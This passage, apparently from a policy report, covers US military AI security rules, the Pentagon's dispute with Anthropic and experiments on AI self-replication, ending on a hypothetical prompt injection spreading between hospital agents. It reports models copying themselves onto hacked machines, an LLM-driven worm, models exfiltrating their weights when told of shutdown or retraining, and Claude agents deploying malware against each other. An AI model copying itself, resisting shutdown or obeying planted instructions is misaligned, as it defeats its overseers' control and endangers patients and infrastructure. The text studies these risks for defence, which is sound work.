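Congress dealt with model security more directly in the defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy covering threats such as tampering, prompt injection and the theft of models. It also ordered a security framework for companies that supply AI to the military. These provisions require the Pentagon to manage known weaknesses, much as utilities must, but they don't forbid it to use a model that has them.

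Trump's June memorandum added similar duties. It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it gave officials 120 days to write baseline security practices and standard test methods. The memorandum's annex on sensitive issues will stay classified, and some of the practices and test methods may too.

One published Pentagon rule sets a clear limit on AI use by function. Since 8 September, a person has had to review and approve AI-written changes to software that is critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule treats all AI-generated code as unverified, so it doesn't depend on anyone proving that the model is safe.

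Congress may pass more laws on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons. By mid-November, the House had passed its own version of the 2027 defence bill but the full Senate had not, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027.

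### Human control of nuclear weapons

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress then made it policy, though not a prohibition, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

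Guidance issued under Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, set a firmer rule, barring agencies from using AI to remove the human from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's June memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex may. The plainest public ban therefore appears to be gone, although Congress's statement still stands and nothing in the memorandum suggests that the United States wants to automate a launch.

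### The Pentagon's case for speed

In an AI strategy dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment normally means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. It is different from security, but a model that obeys an instruction planted by an enemy is not doing what its users intend.

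The strategy turns this judgement into procedures. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. His list of possible "blockers" includes testing and evaluation, contracting, and data sharing. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

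There is a good security argument for adopting new models quickly. The best models of 2026 resist planted instructions far better than those of a year earlier, so an army that took two years to approve each model would be using more vulnerable ones. Soldiers also find faults that laboratory testers miss. But a serious attempt to break a model's defences can take months, and the Pentagon could not finish one in 30 days unless it had early access to the model. It could put new models into office work within 30 days and take longer over targeting, but the strategy makes no such distinction. Its projects include AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

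The June memorandum is more balanced, since it pairs rapid adoption with "rigorous" testing, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from caution to speed. The Pentagon is also rushing to get a new Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots working by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders expect the defence secretary to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want.

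An October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives a rare view of how the Pentagon handles known risks in its AI systems. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. This is partly reassuring, because teams that look for risks usually find some. The other answers are more worrying. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts.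 Ten projects are too few to represent more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

### The case against commercial models in targeting

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made the main case for restriction in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that the debate about AI and national security has focused on whether models might help someone build a biological weapon, and has neglected how armed forces already use them to gather intelligence and choose targets.

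The researchers suggest on security grounds that armed forces keep military AI separate from commercial models. Their first reason is that a military buyer can't rule out poisoning in a model trained on the public internet. An enemy can also buy or download the same model, or a similar one, and practise attacks in private. If the military adapts the model with its own secret data, the original weaknesses remain. The researchers add that commercial models contain personal data, which can help an enemy identify and track people.

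Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet established engineering risk thresholds. They think AI companies have replaced these thresholds with looser ideas of safety, and that the supposed arms race has become an excuse for accepting the looser ideas. A fault rate high enough to ground an aircraft should still ground it when the faulty part is an AI model.

Commercial models are heading for military networks. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions plans to put Grok, xAI's chatbot, on classified and unclassified ones.

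The Pentagon could argue that it can run these models on closed networks, where outsiders can't reach them. This stops an enemy from typing into the model, but the model will still process intercepted messages and captured documents that the enemy wrote. Purpose-built models are vulnerable too, since an adversarial example can still fool an image model trained only on secret military photographs. Separating military models from public ones would therefore protect against poisoned web text and make it harder for attackers to practice, but it wouldn't make a targeting model trustworthy.

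### How people have fooled military models

The best-known public example is a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people while US Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people by how they looked when walking, so it failed to detect Marines who looked different.

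This was a small, informal trial of an early system, and engineers could have added somersaults to the training data the next day. It is still useful evidence because the Marines fooled the system without computer skills or access to the model, by doing something its developers hadn't thought of.

DARPA has also studied more technical attacks. Its GARD programme, which began around 2020, developed defences for models and tools for testing them, including against printed patterns placed in front of a camera. A newer programme, SABER, is meant to build a team that attacks the AI in battlefield systems under operational conditions. Laboratory studies have repeatedly shown that such attacks are possible, but they give little idea of how well the attacks work on a moving vehicle in the rain with several sensors. The public doesn't know how often deployed American systems fail such tests, and the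 Pentagon has good reasons not to publish the answer.

Models can also fail without enemy interference. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for detecting missiles in images. It did well on images taken from one angle but was right only about 25% of the time when the angle and the number of missiles changed. The program still reported 90% confidence, so an operator who trusted that number would have had no warning of the errors. An enemy might also be able to avoid detection just by arranging its missiles differently.

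### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon ordered the removal of a commercial model in 2026 because of a dispute over contract terms, not security flaws of this kind. Anthropic's terms allowed national security agencies to use its model Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth's January strategy required contracts to permit "any lawful use". In February he gave the company three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

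The Pentagon holds that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful missions the military may carry out. It feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic feared that the military would use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

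Courts have reached different results under two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

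Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Other federal agencies may still use Claude under this ruling.

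The dispute was about permitted uses and whether the model would work when needed, and had very little to do with prompt injection or poisoning. The majority's reasoning could still matter for them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. If a supplier's theoretical ability to interfere is an unacceptable risk, an enemy's demonstrated ability to do so should worry the Pentagon at least as much. However, the law is aimed at particular suppliers and may be a poor tool against a weakness that nearly every supplier's model shares.

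### Does a system the enemy can turn give an advantage?

The argument from competition is that a rival will field AI whatever the United States does, so a country that waits for safer systems will lose. This assumes that an AI system will keep working for the side that owns it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model helps an army find 30 enemy missile launchers a day when its analysts alone would find 20. Over 50 days the army finds 500 more launchers than it would have without the model. But the enemy has discovered a paint pattern that makes the model ignore launchers, and first uses it on the day of its main offensive. The model finds none that day. If the army kept its analysts, it might still find 20, but if it replaced them, it would find none. Unlike an accident, an attack can be timed for the worst possible day, so the model's success over the previous 50 days is poor evidence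 of how it will perform during the offensive.

A rival that rushes to deploy military AI has the same security weaknesses, because nobody has a complete fix for them. Its early lead lasts only until somebody learns to fool its models. The slower side might do better to spend its money on finding ways to fool those models than on building similar ones.

Waiting can still do harm. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can steer itself over the last few hundred metres may still hit its target. The AI adds a weakness but removes one that the enemy exploits every day. An army that refused the AI would lose drones, and probably soldiers, while it waited for a model that no one can deceive. The damage from a fooled drone is also limited if it can fly only a short distance for a few minutes.

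Speed has another advantage if the army can retrain its models quickly. When the enemy invents a new decoy, the army can add photographs of it to the training data for the next version. Retraining works much better against decoys that the enemy uses every week than against a trick it saves for later. It also works better against attacks on image models than against prompt injection, which still works after many rounds of retraining.

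How far competition justifies accepting a flawed system depends on what the system does. The argument for speed is strong in logistics. A model that predicts which aircraft will need new parts can save time and money, and a storekeeper can check the stock by counting it. An enemy who got into a supplier's records might send engines to the wrong base just before an operation, so the army should keep reserves and have a person approve large shipments. With those precautions, a general restriction would do more harm than good.

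**Intelligence analysis** is harder because agencies, unlike hospitals, get much of their material from people who want to mislead them. An LLM that summarises intercepted messages will inevitably read text written by the enemy. Human analysts can be deceived too, as German ones were before D-Day by the Allies' inflatable tanks and false radio traffic. But a trick that works on a model can mislead every analyst who relies on it, and the enemy can test it on a copy of the model first. Still, agencies collect far more than their staff can read, so most of the material would go unread without the model. A sensible compromise would let the model search and translate but not act, and require analysts to check the originals before the agency shares an important conclusion.

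An enemy that can make a targeting model label a school as an arms depot can cause an atrocity and let the other side take the blame. It might also get an army to fire on its own vehicles. A second source that doesn't pass through the model, such as a scout or a different kind of sensor, protects against this, and so do fixed limits on where a weapon may strike. Both use up some of the time the model was meant to save. When missiles are seconds away from a ship, the crew may have no time for either, and an automatic defence that shoots only at fast incoming objects is easier to justify. Few other targets are so urgent. For most strikes, an army that has no time for a second check has little reason to believe the model is helping it hit the right targets faster.

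The competition argument is weakest for nuclear command. A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back, and missile submarines at sea let it do so without having to decide within minutes. Faster AI therefore adds little, while a mistake could kill millions. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system, which used no modern AI, mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. If a language model had written a fluent, confident assessment of the same data, he might have found it harder to doubt the warning.

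AI could also help here, by comparing more sensors and giving leaders more time to think. But keeping a human in charge of the launch isn't enough if a model has shaped everything that person knows. A president could personally decide to launch, as American policy requires, because of a false warning caused by an enemy or a software fault. The limit has to cover the warning as well as the launch, so that people check any alarm from a model against sensor data the model hasn't processed, and confirm it, before anyone presents it to the president as fact.

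## What experiments on self-replication have shown

Several AI systems have copied themselves onto other computers in laboratory tests. In nearly all of these tests, researchers told the system to copy itself and gave it a target that was easy to break into. The results are good evidence of what current models can do under favourable conditions, but much weaker evidence of how far a copy would get on a defended network or whether a model would try without instructions.

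### Prompts, programs and weights

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) separates capability (whether a system can copy itself if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). If a criminal runs the model, the risk depends on capability, because the criminal supplies the goal. Whether a model might escape from its owner on its own initiative also depends on propensity.

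What is spreading also matters. It can be a piece of text, a program that calls a model somewhere else, or the model's own weights.

A malicious prompt needs the least to replicate. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated one that spread between AI email assistants. Each assistant followed the planted text and passed it on in its own messages. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines a more persistent kind, in which the text is saved in files that an agent rereads, so it can still influence the agent long after the first message. These attacks copy only the text, which runs on models the victims already use, so they need no powerful hardware. Malicious prompts are therefore the most relevant kind of self-replication for a clinic's assistant that reads and answers letters, although an assistant that can't send anything can't pass the text on.

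A program that calls a model is ordinary malicious software that sends prompts to an LLM on another machine. Anthropic warns that such a program could use stolen accounts at commercial AI companies, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. If a company noticed, it could cancel the accounts and cut off the program's access to the model.

An AI system replicates itself in the strict sense only if it copies its own weights to the new machine, because the copy then depends on neither an AI company nor the original machine. But the weight files are very large, about 119 gigabytes for one model that Air and colleagues used.

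### The first complete copies

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, 2025) tested 32 AI systems. Each consisted of an LLM and a harness, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. The researchers told each system to replicate itself onto another simulated machine, without explaining how, and gave it ten attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the copied model and harness were both running and answering requests.

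Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion. These percentages are rough, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Some of the 21 systems that failed might also have succeeded with more attempts.

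The Fudan systems had access to the second machine from the start, so they didn't have to break into it. To replicate, they had to work out which files they consisted of, move those files, install missing software and get the copy running. Some systems still succeeded in further trials where the new machine lacked disk space or had a restricted network connection.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on parts of this task and concluded that the models were far from self-replication. Pan and colleagues suspected that part of the difference came from their harness, which made the model plan several steps ahead. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on the group's earlier work, accepts that the models copied themselves but says they didn't meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which also requires agents to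 gather resources and cope with new obstacles in the outside world.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the skills needed for self-replication separately. Its RepliBench tests, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, contain 86 tasks in 20 groups. They cover obtaining computing power and other resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running for a long time. The researchers concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many parts of the process. The models could deal with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to install copies and keep their access.

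One of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which models' success rate on such tasks, as measured by AISI, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously during these evaluations. The 60% is not the chance of a complete replication, and AISI says that even success on every RepliBench task wouldn't guarantee one. If a replication took ten steps and a model did each correctly 90% of the time, it would complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

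### Palisade's test of hacking and copying together

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research reported more than 1,000 runs of an experiment that combined breaking into a machine with copying a model onto it. In a typical run, they told an agent on one simulated machine to break into a second, copy a model and its harness there, and start them. The run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

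| Model doing the work | Weights it installed | Working copies, excluding refusals | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 | 33% |

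The Qwen models could copy themselves because their weights are open. Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can spread another model rather than copy itself.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and if those count as failures, its success rate falls to 7%. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating what a criminal could do, because the refusals were inconsistent and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. But the refusals are important for estimating what the model would do by itself, and they are somewhat reassuring.

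For some models, getting a copy working was harder than breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but got a copy working in only two. Its successors improved mostly at moving and starting the model. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers this rapid improvement the new part of the result.

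The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Using Qwen3.5-122B, they saved successful copies and had them attack new targets with different flaws. The success rate was 9% at the second target and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Nobody intervened after the first prompt, and the chain took 2 hours 41 minutes. If each step had a 33% chance of success, only about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps, so this run shows that a chain is possible but is weak evidence about how often one would succeed.

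These targets were deliberately easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defences such as a firewall or intrusion detection. Each also held login details that a real web application would rarely expose, and had the hardware needed to run the model. The prompt named the target, so the agents didn't have to search for one. Air and colleagues think finding machines that are reachable, easy to exploit and powerful enough to run the model would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

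Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who wasn't involved in the research, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited flaws to copy itself onto a new server, and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet done it with a locally run LLM outside a laboratory.

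### A worm that chooses its own attacks

An ordinary computer worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so operators can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that they had built a prototype that instead uses an LLM to look for a weakness in each machine and choose a matching attack.

The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most LLMs. The researchers released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time for seven days without human help. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities per run, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies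 reached a seventh generation.

Most of these copies didn't include the model's weights. The worm installed the LLM only on machines with a suitable GPU, and copies on other machines sent their queries to those. Hospitals and utilities have many devices far too weak to run an LLM, but such devices could still carry the worm if they could reach an infected machine running one.

The worm also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Such warnings are meant to help defenders, but a worm like this would have plenty of time to use them against operators that take months to install patches.

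Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI that the worm detected a vulnerability about 80% of the time, exploited it 53% of the time and then replicated 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives each attack about a 37% chance of success. The worm still reached more than 60% of the machines because its copies could retry difficult targets.

This was easier than it would normally be because every machine on the network had at least one planted vulnerability and none ran active defences. Guan and colleagues had also helped the worm beforehand by building a harness that divided the attack into stages, stored earlier results and supplied ready-made tools for routine jobs. They didn't design the worm to hide, so the experiment can't show whether a stealthier version would escape detection.

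The worm rewrote its own code several times after a failed attempt. Guan and colleagues had expected that they couldn't rely on any safeguard the worm could reach, so they contained it with controls outside the simulated machines.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

A replicating model that could run on household electronics would no longer need expensive GPUs. Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from this, as they write in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026. They tested parts of the process separately.

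Researchers tested whether a small model could get an LLM running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. The researchers also connected 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran Gemma4-26B across them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. That is roughly one word every three or four seconds.

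In another test, researchers had a model try to spread an LLM across eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the researchers had also removed some of the security steps.

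Zhou and Freeman's term for this, "end to end replication", is generous because GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself, and the model it installed was far less capable. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Anthropic stressed that it had not shown an autonomous system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

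The forecast is that models of up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The researchers measured that rate with an index of general ability. A small model could do well on that index and still make mistakes in a long sequence of steps, which is where the small models in these tests failed.

Spreading this way would also be very slow. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, setting up a model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B. A conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Even two million hijacked devices, about as many as the Kimwolf criminal network had at its peak, would provide only about as much computing power as 40 high-end GPUs. The stronger reason for concern is that nobody could shut such a network down from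 one place.

In the near term, AI may do more damage by helping people write fast conventional worms that contain no model. GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* includes a 2025 survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that widely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite attacks. This is a forecast by a small group, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

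### Do models try without being told?

AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, but other researchers have provoked some by giving models a reason to replicate. Pan and colleagues gave some systems an unrelated task and let them discover that people intended to shut them down. In some cases, a system then copied itself without explicit instruction.

Air and colleagues describe three more experiments of this kind. In one, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the LLMs they tested tried to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and were under operational pressure. Starting extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle a heavy workload on such servers, so some of these models may simply have been doing the job badly. In another, Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models that they would be replaced, and some tried to copy their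 weights to another server.

The highest rates come from Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. All of these experiments gave models an unusual opportunity or motive, so they can't show how often a model would try this during ordinary work.

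In an Anthropic test that was closer to ordinary work, three copies of Claude had to translate the same shared program into different programming languages, which put them in conflict. They deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. This suggests that an agent might spread something harmful just because doing so helps with its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July similarly did things nobody had asked for. The test doesn't show that Claude tried to copy its weights, because malware can replicate without containing a model.

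An agent may therefore copy itself without any wish to survive. If a second copy would help it finish a long job, it has a reason to make one. Air and colleagues expect this incentive to matter more as companies train agents to pursue longer-term goals, though they think current systems may not yet have a lasting motivation to replicate.

### When copies multiply

A population of copies grows on average only if each copy produces more than one new copy before somebody removes it. If each copy makes *n* attempts and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the condition for growth is:

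*n* × *p* > 1

Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in one third of its runs. At that rate, a copy that made three attempts would on average only replace itself, so the number of copies would grow only if each made at least four. The table shows the same calculation for other measured rates.

| Test | Success rate | Fewest attempts per copy for growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guan and colleagues' worm, one full attack | 37% | 3 |
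| Qwen3.6-27B, first target | 33% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 19% | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second target | 9% | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third target | 6.4% | 16 |

If the last rate is rounded to 6%, the threshold is 17 attempts. Small samples make the other thresholds uncertain too. For Qwen3.6-27B, the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%, which would put the threshold between three and five attempts.

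The 81% for Opus 4.6 doesn't belong in this table. Each copy it installed would be a Qwen model, so the next generation would spread at Qwen's rate.

Small changes near the threshold have large effects. With four attempts per copy and a 33% success rate, each generation would be a third larger than the last, and one original copy would lead to about 18 in the tenth generation. With five attempts, it would lead to about 165. Growth isn't certain even above the threshold, because the first few copies may all fail. With four attempts per copy, a population starting from one copy would die out about 43% of the time.

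How fast a self-replicating model spreads depends on how long each copy takes to make the next. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million TV boxes at 28 hours each would take one agent about 6,300 years. That understates the threat, because the copies would work in parallel. If every infected box infected another every 28 hours and none failed, one box would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. The real spread would be much slower, because some attempts would fail and a model like Gemma needed 15 boxes to run at all. But because the number of copies can keep doubling, even a slow replicator could become a serious problem if nobody removed it.

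These calculations treat every attempt as independent and assume that a copy never runs out of targets. In real networks, a copy that fails against a well-defended server will probably fail there again, and growth slows once the poorly defended machines are infected.

### What real defences would change

Defences can reduce the number of attempts, the success rate or both. Suppose each copy could make ten attempts on an open network, with a 33% chance of success each time. It would produce 3.3 new copies on average. If splitting up the network left only five machines within reach, and better passwords and patching cut the success rate to 15%, the average would fall to 0.75. The outbreak would eventually stop, even though neither measure was close to perfect.

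*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to similar measures against the June worm. Operators can still block the routes it spreads through by dividing networks, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and installing patches. Preventing ordinary devices from contacting GPU servers they don't need would also help, because the worm's smaller copies depend on those servers to choose their attacks.

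Fast detection would also help. In Palisade's tests, a replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If an operator isolated each infected machine within 90 minutes, a copy making one attempt after another would have time for about three at most. At a 33% success rate, that limit would be just enough to stop growth. But companies often notice intrusions much later. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days, enough for hundreds of attempts.

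A model that carries its weights should be easier to notice than most malware. O'Reilly thinks sending 100 gigabytes to every new victim would be easy to spot with even moderate monitoring. Such transfers are routine at an AI company and might not attract attention there, but they would stand out more on the control network of a waterworks, which normally carries small sensor readings and commands. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine, so operators need to watch traffic from the internet as well as between their own computers.

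Replicators could also spread more slowly to avoid detection. TechRadar reports that Anthropic thinks this tradeoff favours defenders, because a worm that spreads quickly leaves more traces, while one that sends its files slowly gives operators more time to find it.

None of the experiments measured how well these defences work against a model that adapts to them. Cleaning up could also be harder than with an ordinary worm. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies can reinfect a cleaned machine, so a hospital would have to close the route the copies used before reconnecting the machine. An outbreak that is dying out can still do serious harm, because a single copy on a hospital's medication system could injure patients without spreading to another machine.

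## Does self-replication justify limits on deployment?

Self-replication would be a reason to keep AI out of hospitals and utilities if four claims were true:

1. Some AI systems can copy themselves onto other machines.
2. Nobody can stop a spreading system with a single off switch.
3. Hospitals and utilities have many poorly defended machines, and failures there can kill people.
4. Limiting where organisations use AI lowers the risk.

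The laboratory evidence supports the first claim, at least for easy targets. The third claim is hardly in dispute, since attackers reached many American water systems in 2026.

An AI company can cut off a self-replicating program that relies on its model, but not a copy that carries its own weights. Air and colleagues warn of a growing population of agents "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down". Halstead and Righetti (2026) report in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that an accidental kill switch in the 2017 WannaCry worm halted it after seven hours. They estimate that the worm still caused about $1 billion in damage, and that a worst-case version could have caused around $100 billion.

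The fourth claim is the weakest. A hospital could be involved in AI self-replication in several ways, and limits on the hospital's own AI help much more in some of these cases than in others.

### A worm that arrives from outside

Suppose a contractor plugs a laptop into a hospital's network. The laptop carries a worm like the one researchers tested in June, which uses a language model to look for a weakness in each machine. The worm finds an unpatched server, steals a password and spreads to the computers that store patient records.

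This attack doesn't use the hospital's own AI, so the worm would have found the same server and password even if the hospital had banned every AI tool. WannaCry, which contained no AI, disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries by exploiting one vulnerability, according to CleverHans, the website of a group that worked on the June worm. It affected about a third of the public health trusts in England, although Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier.

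A single patch would have protected a hospital from WannaCry, but a worm that can choose among many flaws would try another. The hospital's main protection would be wider patching and a divided network. Limits on its AI would help only a little, for instance by denying its AI assistants access to passwords and blocking ordinary devices from connecting to servers that run models. A ban that also covered defensive AI could make the hospital slower to notice the worm.

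Limits on releasing models might do more. Halstead and Righetti think the hardest part of building a very damaging worm is finding an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that works without any action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. Few attackers can find one. WannaCry and another worm, NotPetya, used exploits that the NSA had developed and a hacking group had leaked less than three months earlier.

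Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI helped many more people find such exploits. They compared two policies with the unrestricted release of a model's weights. Under one, the developer would keep the weights private and add safeguards. Under the other, trusted defenders would get the model four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median forecaster thought that either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough, which is a reasonable worry for hospitals that take months to install patches. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so the survey is weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

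Release limits also can't undo earlier releases. The Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are already public, and no government can recall every downloaded copy. Open models also have defensive uses, including research into how these worms behave.

### A malicious prompt that passes between a hospital's agents

Suppose a hospital uses separate AI agents to write discharge summaries, manage the pharmacy and book appointments, and each reads the others' notes. A letter from outside contains a hidden instruction to leave allergies out of every note and to repeat the instruction at the end. The discharge agent follows this instruction, which spreads when the pharmacy agent reads the discharge agent's note.

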